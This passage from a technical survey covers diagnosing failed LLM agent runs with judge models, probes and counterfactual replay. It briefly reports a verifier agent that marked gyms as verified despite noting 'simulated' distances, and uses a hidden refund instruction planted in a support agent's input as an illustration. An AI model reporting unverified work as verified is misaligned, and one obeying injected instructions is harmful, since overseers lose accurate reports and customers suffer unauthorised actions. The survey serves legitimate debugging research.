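A team in this position can feed the recorded prompt and answer to an open model, as Tan and colleagues did. This may help find unsupported answers, but it can't show where the hosted model got a figure. A more direct way to investigate that is to compare the hosted model's answers when it is given the retrieved documents with its answers when it is given random ones. Yeh and colleagues base their context score on the same comparison.

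Even with an open model, a full reading of an agent's run may be impractical. InterpDetect took 42 seconds per example with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Examining a single disputed token, such as "30", takes less computation because the investigator needs only the attention from that position to the earlier text, which grows linearly with context length rather than quadratically.

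## Asking a judge model which step went wrong

A judge model needs only the trace, so a team can use one even when it has only API access to the agent's model. In the usual form of the task, called failure attribution, the judge reads the trace of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Most of the test runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles, such as planner, searcher and checker, work on one task and exchange messages.

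### Which step counts as decisive

Researchers define the decisive step in at least three ways. The simplest picks the earliest error, meaning the first step at which an agent did something wrong. Another picks the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this version as a formula. Let Z be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Keep everything in the run τ before step t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the system continue, which gives a new run τ(t). The decisive step is then

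t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ(t)) = 1.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead pick the earliest point after which failure is inevitable, taking each agent's duties into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have caught it, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then.

These definitions can give three different answers for the same trace. Suppose the shop uses a team of agents, and the true return window is again 30 days.

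| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Notes from memory that the window is 60 days, and asks for a search |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens an outdated help page that gives 60 days, although the current policy is the next result |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts "60 days", trusting the page over the planner's note |
| 4 | Checker | Should compare the draft with the current policy, but approves it |
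| 5 | Writer | Sends the answer |

The earliest error is the planner's note at step 1. The second definition gives step 2, because the writer would still have followed the page even if the note had been corrected. The third gives step 4, because the checker could still have stopped the answer. Under each definition, a different agent is at fault and a different repair is needed. The word "inevitable" is also open to interpretation. If the checker approves nearly everything, failure was practically certain from step 2, and step 4 is decisive only because the checker was supposed to catch errors.

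The second definition has trouble when a run contains two independent errors. If the customer had asked for the last possible return date, and an agent had also misread her delivery date, correcting either error alone would still give a wrong date. Such runs may be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 34 of them it recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure need not have a single correct attribution, and introduces a benchmark that keeps the differing views of several experts.

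### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the task in May 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, which typically last about 10 steps. Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents, produced the other 58, which are called hand-crafted in the benchmark and typically last more than 30 steps.

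The researchers prompted judges in three ways:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the whole trace and names the agent and step.
- Step-by-step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it decides that the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the judge says which half of the trace contains the error, then does the same for that half, until one step is left.

For a trace of 64 steps, the first of these methods takes one call, the second takes up to 64, and the third takes six. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step.

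Judge models have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of the benchmark.

| Judge | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
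| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one run in the last column. Still, the best judge misses the labelled step in nearly half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones.

Some of these misses may be due to the labels. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 traces for crashes. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of the 25, the label assigns the error to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. The labeled agent may well have made a real mistake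 earlier, but a judge can be marked correct for blaming it even though the final answer came from the harness.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 88 runs and compared its annotations with the human labels. Claude placed the origin of the fault at the labelled step in 40 runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or a list of supposed facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. No human checked a sample of Claude's annotations, so the comparison can't show whether Claude or the human labels were right where they differed.

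### Labels from injected errors

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid the labelling problem by creating the failures themselves. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject an error there and let the system continue. This gave them 12,326 failed runs, based on 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video.

These labels are more likely than a reader's opinion to identify what caused a failure, because the same opening steps had already led to a success. But a system that succeeded once might have failed on a second attempt even without the injected error. Continuing several times from the same point without the error would show how often this happens.

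Jin and colleagues tested judges on 1,251 of the text runs. GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in 33.3% of them with the all-at-once prompt and 63.6% step by step. The same judge scored 19.0% step by step on the long Who&When runs, but the right step is also harder to guess in those runs. Picking a step at random was right 5.8% of the time, compared with 25.7% on the text runs. Injected errors in single-agent runs seem even easier to locate, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

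ReCast is a trained detector that ranks steps using an open model's internal activity as it reads the trace. It reached 91.4% on *Who&When Pro* after training on other runs from the same benchmark. After training on a separate collection, it reached 45.4% on the short runs in Who&When and 33.3% on the long ones. Some of the gap must come from the better-matched training data. The detector may also have learned to recognize injected errors, which may not resemble an agent's own errors.

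### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records every prompt, message and tool result, along with each system's configuration. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems. One of these, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

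Of the tested methods that only read the trace, the best found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3% when the trace was complete. It let the judge move around the trace and look up fields as needed. The table shows how its accuracy fell when some of the records were missing.

| Records available | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without task, configuration and design information | 57% | 23% |
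| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, which is the headline relative gain of 76%. Inputs made the largest difference, which is another reason to log the final prompt. These scores assume that the judge knows the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy on complete traces dropped to 26.1%. A team investigating a customer's complaint may know the correct answer, but a team searching thousands of unlabelled runs usually won't.

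The experts who labelled the runs didn't always agree at first either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step went wrong. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

It is hard to say which prompt is best. In the TraceElephant tests, the all-at-once prompt found the faulty step more often than the step-by-step prompt (28.1% against 16.7%). Jin and colleagues found the reverse with three newer judges on two of the same three systems. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged Captain-Agent runs, step-by-step scored 29.4% and all-at-once 14.9%. A team should probably compare the prompts on a few dozen of its own labelled failures.

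### Where a hallucination began

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a narrower problem, closer to the refund case. Their runs end in a plausible but wrong answer, and the judge has to find the step where the hallucination began and explain it. They count any such answer as a hallucination, so one copied faithfully from an outdated page would qualify. Like Jin and colleagues, they define the step to find as the earliest one whose correction would make the answer right.

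The benchmark has 693 runs by seven agent systems, with an average of 7.6 steps. In 443 of them, the final answer is wrong. Ten annotators sorted the faults into five categories:

- Planning: the agent introduces a false fact or sets the wrong subgoal.
- Retrieval: the agent writes a bad query, retrieves false information or misrepresents the results in a summary.
- Reasoning: the agent draws a wrong inference or miscalculates.
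- Human-interaction: the user supplies wrong information and the agent passes it on.
- Tool-use: the agent leaves out a necessary tool call, makes an unnecessary one, passes wrong arguments or runs conflicting calls in parallel.

The table shows how often judges located the right step. The middle column averages GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

| Category | Random step | Five commercial models | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
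|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.6% | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | 8.8% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | 10.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% |
| Human-interaction | 7.4% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| Tool-use | 7.2% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| All | 8.7% | 35.7% | 41.1% |

Retrieval faults were much harder to locate than reasoning faults, but much easier than tool-use faults. This is probably because a judge can recheck a calculation from the trace alone, but needs outside knowledge to notice that a retrieved page is false. A missing tool call may leave no sign in the trace. The judges also differed more on retrieval faults than the average suggests, and GPT-5 scored only 26.8%.

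The retrieval category mixes faults that need different repairs. A bad query belongs to the second of the five checks on whether information reached the model, while a misleading summary may belong to the third or fifth. The categories also don't include ignored evidence. If an agent had the right policy in its context but answered from memory, an annotator might file the error under planning, as a false fact, or under reasoning, as a wrong inference from the context.

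The scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary failures, because Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every run on which four judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, fully agreed. They also removed runs with only one or two valid steps. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The judges date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. People also found the task difficult, and their initial agreement on which step went wrong was 77.9%.

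A judge has to detect that an answer is wrong before it can locate the fault. On average, the five commercial models correctly classified 67.7% of runs as hallucinated or not, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### What a judge knows but doesn't say

Zheng and colleagues tested whether weak judges lack the information to find the labelled step, or have it but fail to express it in their answers. They fed Who&When traces to seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the internal vector at the end of each step. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that give each vector a score, to pick out the labelled step. Qwen 7B found the step in at most 14.3% of the short runs when prompted, but a probe on its vectors found it in 47.6%. The probes beat the best of three prompts for all seven models, on both short and long runs.

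They also tried to make the models use this information, with a technique they call grafting. It identifies attention heads that tend to attend to the labelled step, and other heads that strongly affect which step number the model writes. On a new trace, the technique picks a step by a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards writing that number. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and run length, although agent accuracy was lower in three of them.

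Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the failing step internally but don't state it. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, which the prompted models apparently didn't have. A probe could raise its score by learning that the labels tend to fall early in a run or on certain agents, without detecting the failure itself. Testing the probes on failures from a different benchmark would help separate these explanations. As with InterpDetect, the vectors come from the model that reads the transcript, not the agent's own model.

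### Why the transcript limits every judge

A better judge can close only part of the gap. Return to the five-step trace above, and suppose that the writer's reasoning isn't recorded. As in the refund case, the transcript can be the same whether the writer copied "60 days" from the help page or recalled it from training. If the writer copied the figure in a share q of such runs, a judge that sees only the transcript can be right about the cause in at most

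max(q, 1 − q)

of them on average. With q = 0.6, no judge can do better than 60%. Blaming the searcher would be the best guess, but in the other 40% of runs, giving the writer the current policy might change nothing.

Most benchmark labels have the same weakness. The definition in *AgentHallu* refers to a corrected run, but its annotators read the trace, compared it with a worked solution, and followed each error back to where it seemed to begin. High agreement with such labels shows that a judge reads traces the way careful people do. *Who&When Pro* avoids this weakness by causing the error, but that is possible only for staged failures.

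A suspicious-looking step may also be just as common in successful runs, so the shop should give the judge some of those too, without revealing the outcomes. Even if the judge flagged the help page far more often in runs with wrong answers, the page might not be causing the errors. Unusual products might both lead the searcher to the help page and make the writer more likely to guess.

### Using a judge for triage

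Having a judge read a trace usually costs much less than repeating the run. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *MASPrism* that judges can be slow and expensive on long traces, but that replay can require repeated runs with tool calls and outside systems. Replay could also accidentally repeat a real action, such as issuing a refund, while a judge only reads the record. For a shop with 500 failures and time to test 20, a judge is a reasonable way to choose which ones to test.

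The sorting should begin with a simple text search for provider errors and cut-off outputs, since that is how Wang and colleagues found the crashes. The judge can then group the remaining failures by the agent it suspects. Those groups are enough to decide which prompts and tools to look at first, and judges are much better at naming the agent at fault than the step where it went wrong.

It makes sense to ask the judge for several candidate steps. On the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78.0% of the time. These runs are short enough that five random guesses would find the step in perhaps around 60% of cases, so a shortlist saves more work on long traces.

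A judge can also point out evidence that the agents failed to act on, and a person can check this in the trace. In Wang and colleagues' annotations, 68 of the 95 failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 19 others they acknowledged the problem and carried on. In one of these, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 41 runs the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. These 41 are good candidates for ignored evidence, though the evidence may still have affected what the agents did.

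The most useful output from a judge is a proposed test. If its diagnosis is "the searcher failed at step 2", the shop can ask which change at that step should correct the answer, and what result would show that the diagnosis was wrong. The judge might propose replacing the help page with the current policy, and predict that the draft will then say 30 days. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, treats its judge's labels as a secondary signal and confirms a repair by reproducing the same fault. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let their method check its candidates by re-running the system, its step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. That comparison used the experts' labels as the correct answer, so a re-run that found a real cause the experts had missed would get no credit.

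## Re-running the agent from a chosen step

A judge can suggest that an outdated page caused a wrong answer, but testing this requires running the agent again. Replaying the run from an earlier step makes the agent redo its later searches and decisions, so it captures effects that scoring a finished context misses.

### The procedure

1. Define the outcome to count, such as "the answer gives 60 days". A fixed rule is safer than a judge, which adds errors of its own.
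2. Restore everything that the agent could read or act on just before the chosen step, including its history, files, databases and tools.
3. Continue the run many times without changing anything.
4. Restore the same point, change one thing, and continue equally often.
5. Subtract the outcome's rate with the change from its rate without the change to get the effect.

The tester can change the agent's action, a tool's result, the history or the model. The tester can also resample, which means having the same model decide again with nothing changed.

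Suppose the shop tests its judge's diagnosis of the five-step run, in which the searcher opened an outdated help page and the writer sent "60 days". Staff restore the run to the moment the page arrived, then continue it 50 times with the help page and 50 times with the current policy instead. The wrong answer appears in 44 runs with the help page and 6 with the policy (the numbers are invented). The effect is 76 percentage points, with an interval from about 63 to 89, so the page's content probably caused most errors of this kind.

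The unchanged runs show how often the agent recovers by chance, so that those recoveries aren't credited to the new page. Six of the 50 continuations with the same help page also came out right.

It also helps to know how often the agent fails when run from the start. *Before the Fall* compares that rate with the failure rate when a run is continued from a given step. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 contained a point after which failure became distinctly more likely, 5 were likely to fail from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. A high failure rate from the start can still have a specific cause. If the searcher opens the outdated page in nearly every run, replacing the page could fix the problem.

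Replay can repeat real actions, so the shop would need a copy of its order system that doesn't issue real refunds. Shah demonstrates replay with simulated tools and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

### Five operations in Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, provides five operations that a tester can apply at any step.

| Operation | What changes | Example from the 60-day run |
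|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing; the model chooses again | The searcher picks a page again |
| Force an action | The tester dictates the action | The searcher opens the current policy |
| Replace an observation | The tool returns something else | The searcher opens the help page but receives the policy's text |
| Edit the context | The tester alters the history | The planner's note about 60 days disappears |
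| Switch the model | Another model takes over | A larger model writes and checks the answer |

The tool computes its single-step scores by resampling. For each step, it keeps all earlier actions as recorded, then repeatedly lets the model choose again at that step and runs the agent forward. It measures how far the rate of bad outcomes falls below the recorded failure and reports a confidence interval with every effect.

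Resampling an early step also resamples every random choice after it, which complicates these scores. In the earlier example, a support agent receives a hidden instruction to issue a refund. Suppose the agent chooses the refund 40% of the time whenever it decides afresh, and always carries it out once chosen.

| Resampled step | Runs that issue the refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
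| Decide on a refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems as important as the decision, but only because resampling it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, assigning blame to the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, the last one where resampling could still have made the run succeed.

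Which step gets blamed under this rule depends on the number of runs. Suppose the agent backs out 2% of the time when it is about to call the refund tool. Twenty continuations would probably contain no such case, so the blame would fall on the decision. With 2,000 continuations, the interval for the tool call would exclude zero and the blame would move there, even though the agent hadn't changed. A tester should therefore also set a minimum effect large enough to matter.

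Resampling can also miss a mistake that the agent always makes. If the hidden instruction worked every time, all four rows would show 100% and no step would appear to have any effect. Forcing a different action or removing the instruction from the message would reveal that the decision is still the one to correct. *AgenTracer* (2025) replaces an agent's actions with correct ones from an oracle. This shows whether a correct action would have saved the run, whereas resampling measures how often this agent would have saved it by choosing again.

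### Two steps that fail only together

When a failure needs two mistakes, the effects of the individual steps don't sum to their joint effect. Suppose the customer receives the wrong window only if the writer copies the outdated figure and the checker approves the draft without looking. When re-run, each makes its mistake with probability 0.3, independently of the other, so re-running both leads to failure with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the recorded run both mistakes happened and failure was certain, so the two steps together raised the probability of failure by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

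If the tester resamples one step and holds the other at its mistake, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects sum to 1.4. A Shapley value can divide credit among steps as it did among passages, by averaging each step's effect over both orders of holding the mistakes. Holding the writer's mistake first raises the failure rate by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Holding it second raises the rate by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. The average is 0.455, and by symmetry the checker also gets 0.455.

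| How the tester measures the effect | Writer | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other step held at its mistake | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Other step also resampled | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Resample and run forward | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The third row follows from the complication described above, since resampling the writer also gives the checker a second chance. The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the checker.

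The Shapley value divides responsibility for the failure, so a share of 0.455 does not measure the benefit of repairing that step. Making either agent completely reliable would cut the rate of this failure from 9% to zero. To decide which repair to make, the shop needs to know the effect and cost of each.

Shah estimates the values by adding steps in random orders, each paired with its reverse, and re-running every combination. Reusing stored results for combinations that recur would save computation but make the intervals misleadingly narrow. Even a ten-step run, with 50 orders and 20 continuations per combination, would take about 10,000 continuations.

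The published validation uses two synthetic models with known causes. In one, which has three steps, the single-step method correctly picked the middle step. In the other, which matches the case above, the Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with a total of 0.909. These tests are a useful check on the arithmetic and the code, but they don't show how accurately the tool finds causes in real agent runs, where the steps depend on one another and the tester can't restore everything exactly.

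Joint failures do arise in real harnesses, but injecting two faults isn't enough to measure how they interact. In *VERSE* (2026), which develops an automatic optimiser for agent harnesses, single injected faults caused 35.7% of runs to fail, and pairs of faults caused 81.0% to fail. Each pair caused more failures than either of its faults alone. However, two independent faults that each make half of all runs fail would together make 75% fail, so most of a figure like 81% could come from faults that don't interact. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused 44 to 50% of runs to fail, compared with 6.7% for faults in the context.

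### Why a successful repair may not identify the cause

Many replay methods look for a change that makes a failed run succeed. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model to write three corrected versions of each step except the last. They then work out what the rest of the run would have been and give the step a causal responsibility score:

responsibility(s) = 1 if at least one corrected version of s turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

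For each step that scores 1, CausalFlow keeps the successful version that changes the fewest words.

In the 60-day run, three steps could score 1, because the searcher could open the current policy, the writer could put 30 days in the draft, or the checker could reject the draft. The smallest edit to the draft replaces "60" with "30", which corrects this answer but leaves the outdated page in the store, where it will mislead the writer again. A later step can undo an error it didn't introduce, so a score of 1 shows only that changing that step could have corrected the run.

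Taking the best of three attempts also raises the score through luck. If an unchanged continuation from some step succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. A harmless rewording of that step would then score 1 in about half of tests. The score doesn't include a comparison with unchanged continuations, which would reveal this.

Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), though the total is approximate because the counts for one benchmark, on programming, don't add up. The rate ranged from 21.9% on SealQA Hard, which has difficult web-search questions, to 52.4% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. On the two web-browsing benchmarks, they used a language model to predict whether the altered run would succeed, rather than re-running the agent. A manual audit put the precision of the claimed repairs at 90.9% on one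 and 86.2% on the other.

The model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer, but was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures, and by 6 points on the other browsing benchmark. So most repairs on SealQA Hard probably depended on knowing the answer. Such a repair can't show that a step was at fault, because a strong enough hint at almost any step would repair the run.

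Preparing an agent for replay can change it too. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps with recorded dependencies. On GSM8K, this format lowered initial accuracy to 75.0%, from 88.1% when the same model answered freely, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%. Some of the failures CausalFlow explained may therefore have come from the format.

Repairs often work simply because the model gets another attempt. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two kinds of retry on 1,068 failures in which a model had written out its reasoning as equations. Retries that included a diagnosis of the error recovered 18.5% of the failures, and retries without one recovered 15.1%. The difference was statistically significant, but the plain retry still recovered about four-fifths as many. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that the method could locate, and in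 about half of those the false equation was the first step, so at most 16% of all the failures had correct steps before the error that a repair could keep.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for several possible repairs from the start. It divides a failed run into trials, each beginning where the agents made a new plan. For each trial, a model forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from there three times. The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little progress. Most other cases count as inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

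The inconclusive category prevents the common mistake of treating a failed re-run as proof that the diagnosis was wrong. In one run, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. The run failed again, but the original diagnosis could still have been right because the agent hadn't carried out the edit. On tasks from Who&When, 58 to 67% of hypotheses were inconclusive and about 16% were validated. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

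The other two labels are less reliable. If an unedited continuation would succeed 20% of the time, about 10% of useless edits would pass the two-out-of-three test by luck. When a run contains two independent errors, DoVer could label a correct diagnosis of either one as refuted. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two methods that revise the answer at the end of the run, neither of which fixed any of 26 failures. Continuing from the same steps without an edit would have been a more informative comparison.

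*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the replay to revise the diagnosis. The method names a suspect step, tests a patch written for that diagnosis, and treats a change from failure to success as evidence for its final choice. The experiments also include two controls worth copying, a placebo message and patches at the wrong step. If advice to "check the current policy" works equally well at every step, its success at step 2 is not evidence that step 2 caused the failure.

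### Four ways to change an agent's history

Changing an action tests a decision, but an investigator often suspects something the agent read or wrote earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of history manipulation, in which the investigator freezes the run, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue.

| Manipulation | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects the errors in place | The planner's note now says 30 days |
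| Provenance swap | Keeps the words but changes who appears to have written them | The planner's note appears as a search result |
| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless text of the same length | An equally long note about parcel sizes replaces the planner's note |
| Counterfactual injection | Adds an error, an outdated value or a summary | A note saying "60 days" appears in a run that had none |

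An agent may do worse late in a run because of its earlier mistakes or because the text has grown long. Re-running it with a healed history, and again with a placebo history, separates these two explanations. If correcting the mistakes helps while the length stays the same, the mistakes were part of the problem.

A provenance swap can have a large effect without changing the content. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the rate at which models explicitly corrected wrong claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points when the identical claims were moved from the model's own reasoning to messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The shop's writer might likewise question "60 days" in a web page but accept it in its own notes.

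*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with placebo histories in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. For one model, replacing 78 of the 80 remembered rounds with invented records of cooperation raised the cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The effect was smaller for weaker models. The invented records were as long as those they replaced, so the experiment tests the effect of their content, not of length alone.

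Editing the agent's history without changing its environment measures only the effect of what the agent sees. Suppose the agent has issued a mistaken refund. If the tester deletes the refund from the history, the order system still records it, a mismatch that no real run would produce. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the tester has to restore the run to a point before the refund, or change the history and the order system together.

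### Replay certificates

All these comparisons assume that the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that testers should measure how well this holds and report the result as a replay certificate, the rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run under a fixed test procedure. They found no such measurement in Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer or REFLECT.

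The test a restored run must pass depends on the comparison being made. Comparing one altered run with one original run requires exact replay, meaning that a restored run with no alteration repeats every step of the original. If the comparison is between success rates over many runs, restored and live runs need only have the same distribution of outcomes, and the evaluator should show that their success rates differ by no more than a margin chosen beforehand.

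Researchers tested whether a saved state is enough to reproduce a run, using 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, an environment for testing agents. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. Tool calls failed at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and the script retried after each failure. The researchers saved each state, restored it into a process started with the same random seed, and compared the result with the live run.

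| Method of continuing | States that differed from the live run, 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded steps executed again | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Saved state restored | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Saved state and random position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored states had passed a digital fingerprint check and were identical byte for byte, but the snapshots did not include the position in the random number stream. The live run had already used some of the numbers, while each restored process started from the beginning of the stream, so its tool failures came at different moments. Two unrelated random sequences would have produced differences in about 11 and 20 of the 24 states, so restoring the snapshot reproduced the live run's random outcomes hardly better than chance. Saving and restoring the stream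 position removed every difference.

Comparing restored copies with one another or checking the final grade would not have revealed the fault. Five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases because they shared the same wrong position, and the final grade never differed because the script could retry until it succeeded.

Different tool failures may not bias a success rate that averages over many runs with fresh randomness. But if every continuation starts from the same seed, they could all have the same tool failures. The tester would then be treating repeats of the same random failures as independent results, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how such differences affect an agent that uses a language model.

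Copying files back can fail without raising an error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the researchers' restore procedure at first had no effect because the program kept using databases it held in memory, and only a direct comparison of the restored contents revealed the problem. Checking that two branches ran the same recorded commands is also insufficient, because they can still reach different states if one command returns a different result.

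Exact replay may not be possible for agents on hosted models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but the result supports planning for repeated runs. A team using a hosted model could first run 50 unaltered continuations from a restored step alongside 50 live ones, and proceed only if their outcome rates are close.

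### Credit signals used in training

Developers also need to assign credit when they train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent often receives a single reward at the end of a task, for success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on dividing that reward among the steps. The simplest methods give every step the same credit, so in a failed task, a bad tool call on turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct turns that follow it.

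Finer methods usually rely on signals that require less computation than replay:

- Hindsight likelihood shows the model how the run ended and measures how probable each recorded action looks in that light.
- Information gain measures how much a step increases the model's probability of the correct answer.
- Judge scores come from a second model that rates each step, for example as −1, 0 or 1.

Someone investigating a failure could compute the same signals from a trace, but they don't establish causal effects, because each can be high for a step that changed nothing. An action can look natural in hindsight because successful runs always include it, a page can raise the probability of an answer the agent would have reached anyway, and a judge can approve a sensible but unnecessary step.

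The survey defines causal credit through a restored state:

credit = average reward after the recorded action − average reward after a reference action,

with the same starting state and the same rules for continuing in both branches. The number changes with the reference action, the model that continues and the grader, so a credit score means little unless the developer states all three.

It also proves that logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or harmed. Suppose a setting missing from the logs makes the agent open the returns policy for half of its customers and the help page for the other half, and every customer gets the right answer. The policy group might have received wrong answers from the help page, while the help-page group would have received right answers from either. In that case, opening the policy instead of the help page raises the success rate across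 all customers by 50 percentage points. Or the help-page group might have bought from an outside seller and would have received wrong answers from the policy, while the policy group would have received right answers from either. Opening the policy then lowers the success rate by 50 points. Both cases produce the same logs, so collecting more logs would not distinguish them.

### An audit of replay and credit scores

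Replay is the natural standard for judging these signals, but its own results vary by chance. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured how much. The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based environment in which an agent does household tasks, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From 43 runs, Zhang selected four turns each, or 172 in total. At every turn the agent continued from its original action and from each of four alternatives, and the credit was

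credit = P(success | original action) − average P(success | alternative action).

Each action had 16 continuations in one set of replays and 16 in a second, independent set, for a total of 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations. The table shows how closely credit from the first set matched credit from the full second set as the first set grew.

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
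|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

Pearson correlation measures how well the values fit a straight line, and a few large effects can dominate it. Spearman correlation uses only their order. More replay therefore improved agreement about the size of the effects much more than about which turns mattered most. A likely reason is that most turns had little effect, so their measured values lay near zero and chance mainly determined their order. Even with 16 continuations per action, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

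The ranking of steps was more reliable within a single run, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.600, though Zhang could compute this for only 29 of the 43 runs because of ties. The overall correlation of 0.330 is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.134 to 0.517. When debugging one failure, replay of this size may find a step with a large effect, but the full ranking of steps is not very reliable.

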